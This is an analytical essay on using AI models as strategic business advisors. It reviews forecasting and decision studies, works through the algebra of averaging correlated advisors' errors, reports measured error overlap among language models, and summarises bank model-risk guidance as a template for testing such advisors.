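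The team repeated the test on 26 more projects, this time without human judges. GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting scored about 0.69 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 0.63, while GPT-5 Mini fell from 0.71 to 0.49. The second set was harder, since 15% of its pairs finished within $100 of each other, against 5% in the first. Even so, a firm that had chosen GPT-5 Mini because it was cheap and nearly won the first round would have ended up with the weakest of these three models. General reputation was also a poor guide. The two Claude models had strong scores on common benchmarks but finished near the bottom of the models in the first round. Newer models are now in use, so the tournament is better evidence of how well AI models do this kind of task than of which product to buy.

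Csaszar and colleagues studied a narrow task, forecasting how much money Kickstarter campaigns would raise. They apply their findings mainly to early screening, where evaluators rank many options from standard descriptions and outsiders decide the result. A Kickstarter campaign ends within weeks, and the money it raises is an incomplete measure of a venture's success. No competitor reacts to the forecast, and the forecaster doesn't have to make the product work. A company buying a rival, by contrast, has to predict how well it will merge two sales forces, which depends partly on its own actions.

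This evidence is still stronger than what earlier studies offered. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* that business plans written by GPT-3.5 drew at least as much investor interest as those of startups admitted to a leading accelerator, and that a model's ratings of plans correlated with investors' ratings. Neither finding shows whether the plans were good.

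### A leaning toward fashionable strategies

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, reached a far less flattering conclusion. They asked ChatGPT, GPT-5 (through its programming interface), Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral to choose between two options in each of seven business trade-offs, and ran each question 50 times per model. The trade-offs were:

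- exploring new markets or exploiting the existing business
- centralizing or decentralizing
- short-term or long-term performance
- competing or collaborating
- radical or incremental innovation
- differentiation or commoditization (a distinctive product at a premium, or a standard one at low cost)
- automating work or using technology to help workers do it

Almost every model favoured differentiation, helping workers and prioritising the long term. The models differed substantially only on whether to explore new options or exploit existing ones. The researchers attribute these shared preferences to training text that describes innovation and collaboration favourably and cost-cutting and hierarchy unfavourably.

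The researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials on ChatGPT with GPT-5 to see whether better prompts would help. Asking for pros and cons, changing the role or promising a reward moved the answers on differentiation and on helping workers by less than 2%. Answers on the other five trade-offs moved by 22% on average, but mostly because of the order of the options. Swapping the options cut the favoured answer by 19%. In about 15,000 more trials, descriptions of the company shifted answers by 11% on average, sometimes toward the fashionable option and sometimes away from it.

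These results show a strong leaning but not how often the advice was wrong, because the questions had no right answers. An even split between the options, which the article treats as the mark of a neutral advisor, is the wrong standard when the advisor knows little about the firm. Suppose differentiation suits 80% of firms in an industry and the prompt names only the industry. An advisor that always recommends differentiation will be right 80% of the time, while one that recommends it in a random 80% of cases will be right only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

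Uniform answers are a fault only when the prompt contains facts that ought to change them. Some of the descriptions were detailed, but knowing that a company is a bank or a technology startup isn't enough to decide whether it should compete on price. A better test would describe two firms that are identical except that one has the lowest costs in its industry and the other the highest, and check whether the recommendation changes. The wording also matters, because the article describes the low-cost option partly as accepting "price-taker status", which few executives would choose, even though many would follow Walmart and Costco into cost leadership. The article also lacks a human comparison, and consultants given the same one-line questions might lean the same way.

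Forcing a choice also rules out the most useful reply, which is to ask for the missing facts. When the researchers let ChatGPT answer freely, it often recommended doing both, which they call the "hybrid trap". This is poor advice for a firm that cannot be both the cheapest and the most distinctive, but it is reasonable for balancing short-term and long-term performance, since a firm can protect this quarter's cash and still fund a new product.

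None of these objections rules out the effect of option order. Changing the order in which two options are listed changes nothing about the company, so a recommendation that depends on that order cannot be based on the company's circumstances.

Other evidence suggests that context has more influence. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) found that describing an organization's culture substantially changed models' answers on sustainability, especially on long-term versus short-term orientation. *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order* reports a pilot replication with 240 runs on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Specific facts about the organization could completely reverse GPT-4o's recommendation, and it then answered more bluntly. The pilot also casts doubt on Romasanta and colleagues' proposal to ask the model for the strongest case for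 the unfashionable option. Claude failed to follow direct instructions of this kind 75% of the time, compared with 27.5% for GPT-4o. These figures are only a rough guide because the pilot had so few runs.

The findings of the tournament and the trade-off study can both be right. The Kickstarter models had 500 words on each option and a question with a measurable answer, while the trade-off models often had little more than two labels. A preference for popular ideas may also have helped on Kickstarter, where funding depends on popularity. An organization will therefore probably get better advice by asking which of two described products will sell more than by asking whether it should differentiate.

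### What people do with the advice

In the tournament the models worked alone, but in most organizations a manager reads the analysis and then decides. Kanis and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, asked 348 people with business strategy experience which of two Kickstarter ventures would be more successful. One was a water-filter bottle that had succeeded and the other was a charging gadget that had failed. Some participants had a chatbot running GPT-4o, and some had only three minutes to assess each venture.

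Without a time limit, chatbot users covered more than twice as many types of factor as people working alone (9.4 against 4.1). Their accuracy was only slightly higher, with 66% choosing correctly against 62%. Under time pressure, the figures were 65% and 54%. Neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant, and the chatbot users reported more information overload. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a trial with 305 MBA students, likewise found that students generated more alternatives with a model's help.

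The experiment is too small to show that the chatbot was useless. Across both time conditions, 65% of its users and 58% of non-users chose correctly, and with groups of this size the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to +18 percentage points. Everyone also judged the same pair of ventures, so an unusual pair would distort the result. The researchers had told the chatbot to list pros and cons drawn only from the pitch videos, whereas the tournament tested forecasting.

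*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an older field experiment that measured business results. A random half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs got a GPT-4 assistant through WhatsApp, and the rest got a business training guide, which almost nobody used. The assistant had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But entrepreneurs who had been doing well before the experiment improved by about 15%, and those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

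The two groups asked similar questions and received similar suggestions, but they carried out different ones. The weaker performers were especially likely to take generic advice to cut prices and advertise more, which can easily lose money. The stronger performers chose changes that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a detergent that car-wash customers wanted. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a newer model might offer fewer bad suggestions, but someone would still have to recognize the ones that don't fit.

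### Five questions for sorting decisions

Most strategic decisions contain several smaller ones, and an AI advisor may suit only some of them. An organization should therefore break a decision into its parts before choosing what to delegate. For each part, it can ask how soon the result will be known, how easily the choice can be undone, how much it depends on private knowledge, how new the situation is, and whether rivals will react. Slow feedback and irreversibility make an error more harmful, while private knowledge, novelty and reacting rivals make an error more likely. This is a rule of thumb, since researchers have studied little beyond tasks like the Kickstarter one.

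Feedback is useful if it comes within about a year and covers enough cases to separate skill from luck. Even with 30 projects in the tournament, a correlation below about 0.31 could have been due to chance. A firm that sees five results a year will need many years to learn whether its advisor is good.

The finance team can judge how reversible a decision is by estimating the cost of undoing it after a year, as a share of the original commitment. A high share is a reason to look for a smaller first step, such as leasing instead of buying.

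The organization needs to find out who has private knowledge that could change the advisor's answer. If that person can write it down and the organization can safely share it, it belongs in the advisor's instructions. Managers are most likely to abuse this question, because anyone who dislikes a recommendation can claim to know better. A manager who cites private knowledge should therefore name a fact that a colleague can check.

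An analyst can judge how novel a decision is more easily by listing comparable cases with known results. An analyst who can't find ten should not expect a reliable probability from the advisor either. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a conceptual paper, argues that language models do best on tasks that rest on widely published knowledge, because they favour patterns that appear often in their training text. Its claim that such models cannot make scientific breakthroughs has not held up. But nobody can check a new business model until customers have responded, whereas a mathematician can check a new proof straight away. For unfamiliar decisions, the advisor is more useful for suggesting options and objections than for estimating the chance of success.

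Rivals matter if a plausible response from one of them would turn a good choice into a bad one. The advisor can list the likely responses and work out what each would cost. People who have dealt with those rivals should estimate each response's likelihood before they see the advisor's estimate.

The answers help determine which role the advisor should play. Its ranking can serve as the default when results come back quickly, the choice is easy to undo and none of the other answers raises a serious doubt. If feedback is slow or the choice is hard to reverse, people should treat the advisor as a partner and challenge its assumptions. If the decision depends on facts the advisor cannot have, they should use it as a tool for calculations.

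People may not do better than the advisor on the parts they keep. Slow feedback and novelty hamper human judgment as well, and an executive who has closed one factory has hardly any track record. It still makes sense to keep people closely involved in those parts, because they can contribute facts the advisor lacks and because nobody has yet shown that the advisor is more accurate on such questions. If a fair test later showed that it was, the organization should move those questions to the advisor.

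### Acquisitions, a new market and the old factory

The appliance maker might face all three of the following decisions in the same year.

| | Screening acquisition targets | Entering a foreign market | Closing the oldest factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Within a year, on many firms | Years, but months from a pilot | Years, and none on the path not taken |
| Undoing it | Cheap | Cheap for a pilot, costly for a plant | Nearly impossible |
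| Private knowledge | Little | Some | A great deal |
| Comparable cases | Many | Some | Few |
| Rivals' reactions | Minor until bidding starts | Often decisive | Usually minor |
| Advisor's role | Default ranking, with checks | Partner | Tool for costs, partner for options |

Screening is the closest match to the tournament. Suppose the firm has a list of 200 possible targets and time to study 20. The advisor can rank all 200 from standard summaries, and the team can start at the top. Companies the firm doesn't buy usually stay in business, so a year later the firm can compare the ranking with growth in sales or profit across the whole list. This comparison will show whether the advisor can tell strong companies from weak ones, though not whether an acquisition would have paid off.

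The team should also study a few rejected targets chosen at random. If one in twenty rejected targets is a good prospect, a sample of ten has about a 40% chance of including at least one, and four such samples over a year have about an 87% chance. Once the firm is negotiating with a particular company, success depends on rival bidders and on the firm's ability to combine the two businesses, so the advisor should go back to being a partner.

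Decisions about entering a market are more exposed to fashionable advice. An advisor asked whether to launch abroad with a premium range or a cheap one may well favour the premium range whatever the local customers want. The firm would do better to describe both ranges in detail, ask which will sell more units in one city over six months, then run the pilot and compare the result with the prediction. The pilot won't reveal how the local market leader will respond to a full launch. Suppose the launch would earn €4 million a year if the leader does nothing and lose €3 million a year if it cuts its prices. The launch then breaks even when the chance of a price cut is about 57%. The advisor can calculate that figure, but a sales director who has watched the leader fight off earlier entrants may be better at judging whether the true chance is above or below it.

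In the factory decision, the advisor can add up severance, energy and transport costs and suggest alternatives to closure, but an engineer has to settle the question of the heating element. Suppose closure costs €30 million up front and the advisor predicts savings of €13 million a year. The closure would pay for itself in 2.3 years, within the board's three-year target. If the true saving is €10 million a year and the heating element needs €8 million of new tooling, payback would take 3.8 years. Before committing to the closure, the board could pay for the tooling and move production of that one part to another plant for six months. If the trial fails, the old factory can still make the part.

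## Working out what a second advisor adds

The appliance maker's board could put the factory question to a second AI advisor and average the two answers. The benefit depends on how accurate the second advisor is and how often it errs in the same direction as the first. The firm can measure both, then use some short algebra to work out whether the second advisor is worth having.

### The effective number of advisors

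Suppose n advisors each estimate the yearly saving from a closure. Each is unbiased, meaning their errors average zero over many such questions. They are equally accurate, with a typical error of s (the standard deviation of their errors). Any two advisors' errors have a correlation of r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariances of all the ordered pairs. Here there are n variances of s², and n(n − 1) ordered pairs with a covariance of rs² each. Averaging divides the sum by n and therefore its variance by n²:

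variance of the average's error = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

With independent errors, r is 0 and the variance is s²/n. A correlated panel is therefore only as accurate as a smaller panel of independent advisors, and the size of that smaller panel is the effective number of advisors:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

As n grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/r. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out limits of this kind for information sources in general.

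In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. The table applies the formula to correlations of 0.2 and 0.77, for advisors with a typical error of €3 million.

| Advisors | Effective number at r = 0.2 | Typical error of the average | Effective number at r = 0.77 | Typical error of the average |
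|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | €3.0m | 1 | €3.0m |
| 2 | 1.7 | €2.3m | 1.1 | €2.8m |
| 3 | 2.1 | €2.0m | 1.2 | €2.8m |
| 9 | 3.5 | €1.6m | 1.3 | €2.7m |
| No limit | 5 | €1.3m | 1.3 | €2.6m |

When the correlation between advisors' errors is 0.77, a second advisor reduces the typical error by 6%, and adding more advisors can't reduce it by more than 12% in total. Spiro gives 1.3 as the effective size of a panel of three, but that is the upper limit for a panel of any size. At a correlation of 0.2, a second advisor alone reduces the typical error by 23%.

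### The diversity prediction theorem

The formula above describes results over many questions. On any single question, an exact identity holds, which statisticians call the diversity prediction theorem or the ambiguity decomposition:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the advisors − average squared distance of the advisors from their own average

The last term is the panel's diversity. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) takes the identity from a 1994 paper on neural networks by Krogh and Vedelsby. In the table, the true saving from closing the factory is €10 million, the first advisor estimates €13 million, and the second gives one of three answers.

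| Estimates (€m) | Average | Average squared error | Diversity | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 12 | 12.5 | 6.5 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| 13 and 8 | 10.5 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| 13 and 20 | 16.5 | 54.5 | 12.25 | 42.25 |

Second estimates of €8 million and €12 million are equally accurate, since each is €2 million from the true figure. But the €8 million estimate errs in the opposite direction from the first advisor's estimate, so combining the two removes nearly all of the error, while adding the €12 million estimate removes very little. A second estimate of €20 million adds the most diversity but makes the advice much worse.

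Because diversity is never negative, the average always does at least as well as the typical member of the panel, but it may do worse than the best member. A loss of diversity raises collective error only if diversity falls by more than the average squared error does. Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, a prize essay by a Cambridge student, argues instead that collective error rises "mechanically" when AI makes people more accurate but more alike.

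### When averaging makes the advice worse

Few pairs of advisors are equally good. Let the better one have a typical error of 1 and the other a typical error of k, and let both be unbiased. The variance of the plain average is (1 + k² + 2rk)/4. This is below the better advisor's own variance of 1 only if

k < √(r² + 3) − r

Averaging two advisors' estimates equally is more accurate than using the first advisor alone only if the second's typical error is below a certain multiple of the first's. When the correlation between their errors is 0.77, that limit is about 1.13, so a second advisor whose typical error is 20% larger than the first's will make the average worse than the first advisor alone. The limit is about 1.54 at a correlation of 0.2 and 1.73 when the errors are independent.

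This mostly explains the results of the Kickstarter tournament, where panels lost to the best model. The best investor's typical misplacement was about 1.45 times that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. At that ratio, averaging helps only if the errors correlate below about 0.3, and two evaluators who have read the same descriptions probably share more than that. The pooled managers' ratio was about 1.76, too high for averaging to help even if their errors were independent of Gemini's. GPT-5 Mini's ratio was only 1.06, so it could help at any correlation up to about 0.89. It accounted for the main exception Csaszar and colleagues found to the pattern of panels losing. These correlation limits are approximate because the researchers had to turn the averaged positions back into a ranking.

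Giving the weaker advisor less weight avoids the damage but may not improve the estimate much. With ideal weights, a second advisor adds something as long as k is below 1/r, which is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.77. In the example where the weaker advisor's typical error is 20% larger, its ideal weight is 13%, which reduces the error by about half a percent. Above the limit, the ideal weight is negative, so the combined estimate should fall when the weaker advisor's estimate rises.

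Negative weights occur in practice. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) collected probabilities from 15 models on questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Weights fitted to 160 older questions were negative for nine of the models. On 94 newer questions, the weighted panel had a Brier score (the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0) of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the plain average; lower is better. The size of a model's weight depended more on how independent its errors were than on its accuracy.

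That result is less impressive than it looks, because a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. On the newer questions, each individual model did worse than that, and the weighted panel did only slightly better. The panel beat the plain average on just 46 of the 94 questions, though by large margins when it did. Much of its gain may have come from moving overconfident forecasts closer to 50%, which a firm could do with one model.

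Panels do better when their members are about equally accurate. Aitchison and colleagues gave five models the same research material on 113 questions from a 2025 forecasting tournament and looked for the best combination of five forecasts. It had two from a model specially trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but it was the hardest to replace because its forecasts were the least like the others'. Removing it lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The team chose the combination and scored it on the same questions, which inflates its score, and the gaps are small enough that luck may explain part of them.

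A comparison with the best model also assumes that the firm knows which model is best. Csaszar and colleagues could identify the best model only after the money had come in, and when they repeated the tournament on other projects, the models' rankings in the two rounds correlated at just 0.54. A firm without a track record for its candidates is in effect picking one at random. By the theorem, a panel can be expected to beat a random pick, so a panel is a reasonable choice until the firm has enough results to select a single model.

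### How much AI models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On Helm, a public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a leaderboard run by the company HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. These are rates of agreement, so they can't be used as r in the formulas above.

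More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Buying from a second company therefore helps less than one might expect. With accuracy held constant, two models from the same company agreed on errors only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies on Helm, and 7 points more often on HuggingFace. A model from a different company can also be a near copy. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

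*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent models. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Rewording the question or reversing the order of the answers hardly changed the effective number, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9.

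Agreement within such a panel is weaker evidence than it appears. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimous and wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a legal question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

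Different models also share much of the error that remains after asking one model repeatedly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its errors scattered independently around an average. These average errors correlated between models at 0.60 to 0.83, depending on how the correlation was calculated.

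Doshi and colleagues' study of business models produced a more favourable result for large panels. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, individual models often changed their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of two business models. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same verdict in both orders 81% of the time at best, and Claude 2 only 42% with a basic prompt. Combining many evaluations produced rankings that correlated at about 0.67 with those of human experts, and the number of evaluations mattered more than their variety. That makes sense if much of the error was random. But the study compared the panel with experts' opinions, not with how the businesses performed, so any mistake the models shared with the experts counted as a success.

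### What a correlation of 0.77 includes

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model's error on a question was its stated probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and Gemini's correlated with theirs at about 0.75. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers were probably in the models' training data raised the average correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78. These models are several generations old, so the errors of current ones may be more or less correlated.

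Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise. But errors measured this way correlate even between forecasters who share no flaw. Two forecasters who always say 50% each have an error of −0.5 when the event happens and +0.5 when it doesn't. Their errors correlate perfectly, even when the event is a fair coin toss and 50% is the best possible forecast.

The same effect arises with more realistic forecasts. Suppose every event has a true chance of either 80% or 20%, which nobody can improve on. Two forecasters each miss that chance by 20 percentage points, up or down at random and independently of each other. The unavoidable part of their errors, which they share, has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and each forecaster's own misses add 0.2² = 0.04. Even though their misses are independent, their errors correlate at 0.16/(0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8, slightly above Spiro's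 figure.

Uncertainty alone can't explain everything Spiro found, however. The Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, compared with 0.161 for the best model, so people knew a good deal that the models missed. The community may have had fresher news, since the models worked from a question's title and background text. If so, the models shared a gap in information, which a firm can fill by giving its advisors better material. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation between their errors doesn't capture this shared bias, because it measures each model's errors relative to that model's own average.

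Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise a broader objection. An analyst who says that models agree too much needs a baseline for how much independent models would agree. Kim and colleagues' baseline assumes that a model that answers wrongly picks a wrong option at random. But some wrong options are more tempting than others, and some questions are hard for all models. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same two leaderboards with a baseline that gave each answer option its own difficulty. The excess correlations shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

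Their richer baseline also has a weakness. It infers a question's difficulty from how often the models fail on it. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared unrelated, because every shared mistake made a question look hard. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so an analyst has to justify the choice of baseline on other grounds and check whether the conclusion holds under a different one.

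One solution is to measure difficulty without using the models. Kohli used 100 human labels for each pair of sentences and treated a pair as hard if people disagreed about it. Difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall against independent voting on the main dataset, and no more than about a third on any dataset with a finer scale. Some of the overlap in that task therefore comes from the models themselves rather than from the difficulty of the sentence pairs.

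A firm deciding whether to pay for a second advisor can mostly ignore this dispute and use the raw correlation between the advisors' errors. If both advisors fail because a question is hard, averaging them helps no more than if they had learned the same falsehood. The baseline matters when the firm is considering a different kind of advisor. Finding one is worth paying for if the errors come from a shared blind spot, but if they come from uncertainty that no advisor can remove, the board should plan for a wide range of outcomes.

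### Shared error on one decision, repeated bias across many

The correlation r is between different advisors' errors on the same question. One advisor's errors can also correlate across different questions, which matters most to a firm that uses a single advisor for everything. If c is the average correlation between pairs of that advisor's errors over N decisions, the variance of the total error is Ns² × [1 + (N − 1)c].

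For the ten savings in the earlier example, the total error was €30 million a year with a constant bias, and is typically about €9.5 million with independent errors and €18 million if the errors have a correlation of 0.3. Hatmi uses the same formula to count wrong decisions. If each of 100 decisions has a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected number of mistakes is ten, whether or not the errors are correlated. With independent errors, the count will usually fall between about four and 16. At a correlation of 0.2, its standard deviation rises from 3 to nearly 14, so the firm will have many years with almost no mistakes and an occasional year with 30 or more. In Hatmi's simulation of a 200-person organization, worst-case quarterly losses rise by 56% while average errors fall by 38%. These two figures depend on assumptions about how often crises occur and how readily staff defer to AI, and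 nobody has observed them in a real firm.

Once the firm has seen enough results to measure an advisor's repeated bias, it can subtract the usual €3 million from the next estimate. When all the advisors make the same error on one decision, they agree with each other and the outcome isn't known yet, so the firm can detect the error beforehand only by consulting a source that makes different errors.

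A low correlation between advisors' errors doesn't protect against a bias they share. Suppose two models both overstate savings by €3 million on average, with errors that vary independently around that figure. The errors are uncorrelated, but averaging the two estimates doesn't reduce the €3 million bias. The firm should therefore record each advisor's average error as well as the correlation.

### Measuring overlap on the organization's own questions

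Published correlations differ widely between tasks, and none comes from factory closures. A firm can measure its own in six steps:

1. Collect questions like those it will put to the advisors, with results that were not public when the models were trained. Finished cost-saving projects, with the files as they stood before approval, are a good source.
2. Give each advisor the same file in a fresh conversation, without showing it the other's answer. Ask several times and average the answers, so that random error doesn't hide the overlap.
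3. Subtract the true results, and calculate each advisor's average error, its typical error once that average has been taken out, and the correlation between the two sets of errors.
4. Correct for any average error, then compare the ratio of the typical errors with the limit √(r² + 3) − r.
5. Repeat the calculation with the hardest questions left out, using ratings from staff who haven't seen the models' answers. If the correlation falls sharply, the two advisors mostly struggle with the same hard cases.
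6. Test the chosen combination on questions that played no part in choosing it.

Suppose the appliance maker does this with past projects and also has its plant engineers estimate the savings from the same files. The figures below are invented, except for the last column, which is calculated with the formula.

| Second opinion | Its typical error | Correlation with the first advisor | Typical error of the average |
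|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | €3.00m |
| Another AI model | €3.6m | 0.6 | €2.95m |
| Plant engineers | €4.0m | 0.1 | €2.62m |

The engineers are less accurate than the second model but improve the estimate far more. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) likewise argues that choosing the most accurate models for an AI panel is the best rule only when their errors are independent.

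The main difficulty is finding enough cases. If 30 questions give a correlation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.73. With 200 questions, the range narrows to about 0.39 to 0.60. Few firms have 200 finished projects, so most can at best tell a low correlation from a high one.

Where results take years, a firm can still learn something from how much its advisors disagree. If two advisors give probabilities for the same pending decisions, the theorem implies that the Brier score of their average will beat the mean of their two scores by a quarter of their average squared difference. Advisors that typically differ by 20 percentage points have an average squared difference of 0.04, so averaging gains 0.01. The firm can calculate this gain without any outcomes, but it needs them to learn whether the average beats the better advisor. In this example, it will do so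 only if the two advisors' scores differ by less than 0.02. On Spiro's figures, averaging all three models would have lowered the Brier score to about 0.150, from 0.161 for the best of them, so even highly correlated advisors can add a little when they are close in accuracy.

When advisors choose between options instead of giving numbers, the firm should also count how often all of them are wrong on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that this rate can't be calculated from the correlations between pairs of advisors. Suppose three advisors are each wrong half the time, and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated. Exactly two might be wrong on three-quarters of the questions and none on the rest, so a majority vote would be wrong 75% of the time. Or all three might be wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly one on the rest, so a majority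 vote would be wrong 25% of the time.

All 67 of Chen's models failed on the same 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with about 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems. No vote or selection rule can give the right answer to a question that every advisor gets wrong. This limit does not apply to averaging numerical estimates, as with the estimates of €13 million and €8 million.

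### Second opinions that are likely to differ

A firm that wants another AI model can screen candidates by comparing how they write before testing them on its own questions. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. They estimated how much structure two models' answers shared by measuring how much better the answers compressed together than separately, after adjusting for length and the characters used. Models with less shared structure also had fewer wrong answers in common on ten unrelated tests. Five-model panels chosen for low shared structure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable panels. The gain was modest, and the tests had fixed answers, unlike most strategic questions.

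Giving the second advisor different information is more promising than using a different model. If the first advisor works from a finance department file that leaves out the old factory's heating element, every other model that reads the file will miss it too. The second advisor might instead work from maintenance logs, delivery records and customer complaints. It will usually have less information overall, so its estimate may deserve less weight, but its omissions will be different.

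A different method can help in the same way. If the AI advisor estimates the savings by adding up wages, energy and rent, an analyst could look up what other manufacturers saved after closing a plant and how far they fell short of their plans. This comparison can reveal costs that nobody listed, which the advisor's method tends to miss, but it doesn't account for whatever is unusual about this factory. Asking another model to repeat the advisor's method adds little because its estimate would tend to miss the same kind of costs.

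People with local knowledge use different information and methods from the AI advisor, but this helps only if they form their views independently of it. Spiro tested whether AI models' errors had spread to human forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but after Spiro accounted for both moving toward the truth, no clear influence remained (p = 0.36). The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, and Metaculus attracts skilled forecasters, who are less likely than most people to copy a chatbot. The result therefore gives little reassurance about a management team that reads the AI advisor's report before forming a view. The appliance maker should collect the engineers' estimates before they see the report.

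Some disagreements should be investigated rather than averaged. If one advisor assumes that the heating element needs no new tooling and the engineers expect to spend €8 million, the midpoint of €4 million is probably wrong whoever is right. A quotation from a toolmaker would be more useful. Kohli's panel was right on 91% of the items on which it was unanimous and 63% of the rest, so disagreement helps identify the questions that need checking. In the factory case, a second opinion that leads the company to check the tooling may be worth more than one that changes the estimate by a few hundred thousand euros.

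## Testing the advisor as banks test their models

A firm needs some measure of how good each advisor is before it can decide how much weight to give one or whether to pay for a second. Bank regulators have worked on a similar problem for more than two decades, because banks rely on models to price loans and estimate losses. Most of their methods can be used on an AI advisor with small changes. Comparing predictions with results is much harder to adapt, because it requires more decisions than most firms make.

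### The American guidance of 2011 and 2026

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, was the standard text for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks. Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The regulators treated misuse as a separate danger because a sound model can do damage when people apply it to the wrong question. For example, an AI advisor might rank acquisition targets well but judge factory closures poorly.

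Under this guidance, a bank examines a model's design, data and assumptions to judge its conceptual soundness. It uses ongoing monitoring to check that the model still works as markets and customers change, and outcomes analysis to compare the model's predictions with what happened. All of this depends on effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model or its use changed.

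On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. They kept the main ideas but loosened them. The new text is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it drops the call to review every model at least once a year. A bank should instead match its effort to a model's materiality, which depends on how much business relies on the model's output and what the bank uses the model for. Ignoring the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act if badly managed models lead a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

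A footnote excludes generative AI, which includes chatbots, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself, because the regulators consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". They still expect banks to choose suitable controls for these systems, and did not conclude that the systems are safe.

An AI advisor would have been an awkward fit even for the 2011 guidance, which covered only models with quantitative output. The advisor's estimate that closing the factory saves €13 million a year would probably have counted, but a written recommendation to close it would not. The appliance maker isn't a bank, so neither text binds it. It will probably find the 2011 one more useful, because it gives much more detail on how to carry out each check.

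### Later American steps, and the British and Canadian rules

When the agencies issued the new guidance, they promised to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported that examiners had already begun asking about AI during routine examinations. In September, state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, got their own set of questions, documents and risk tiers, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

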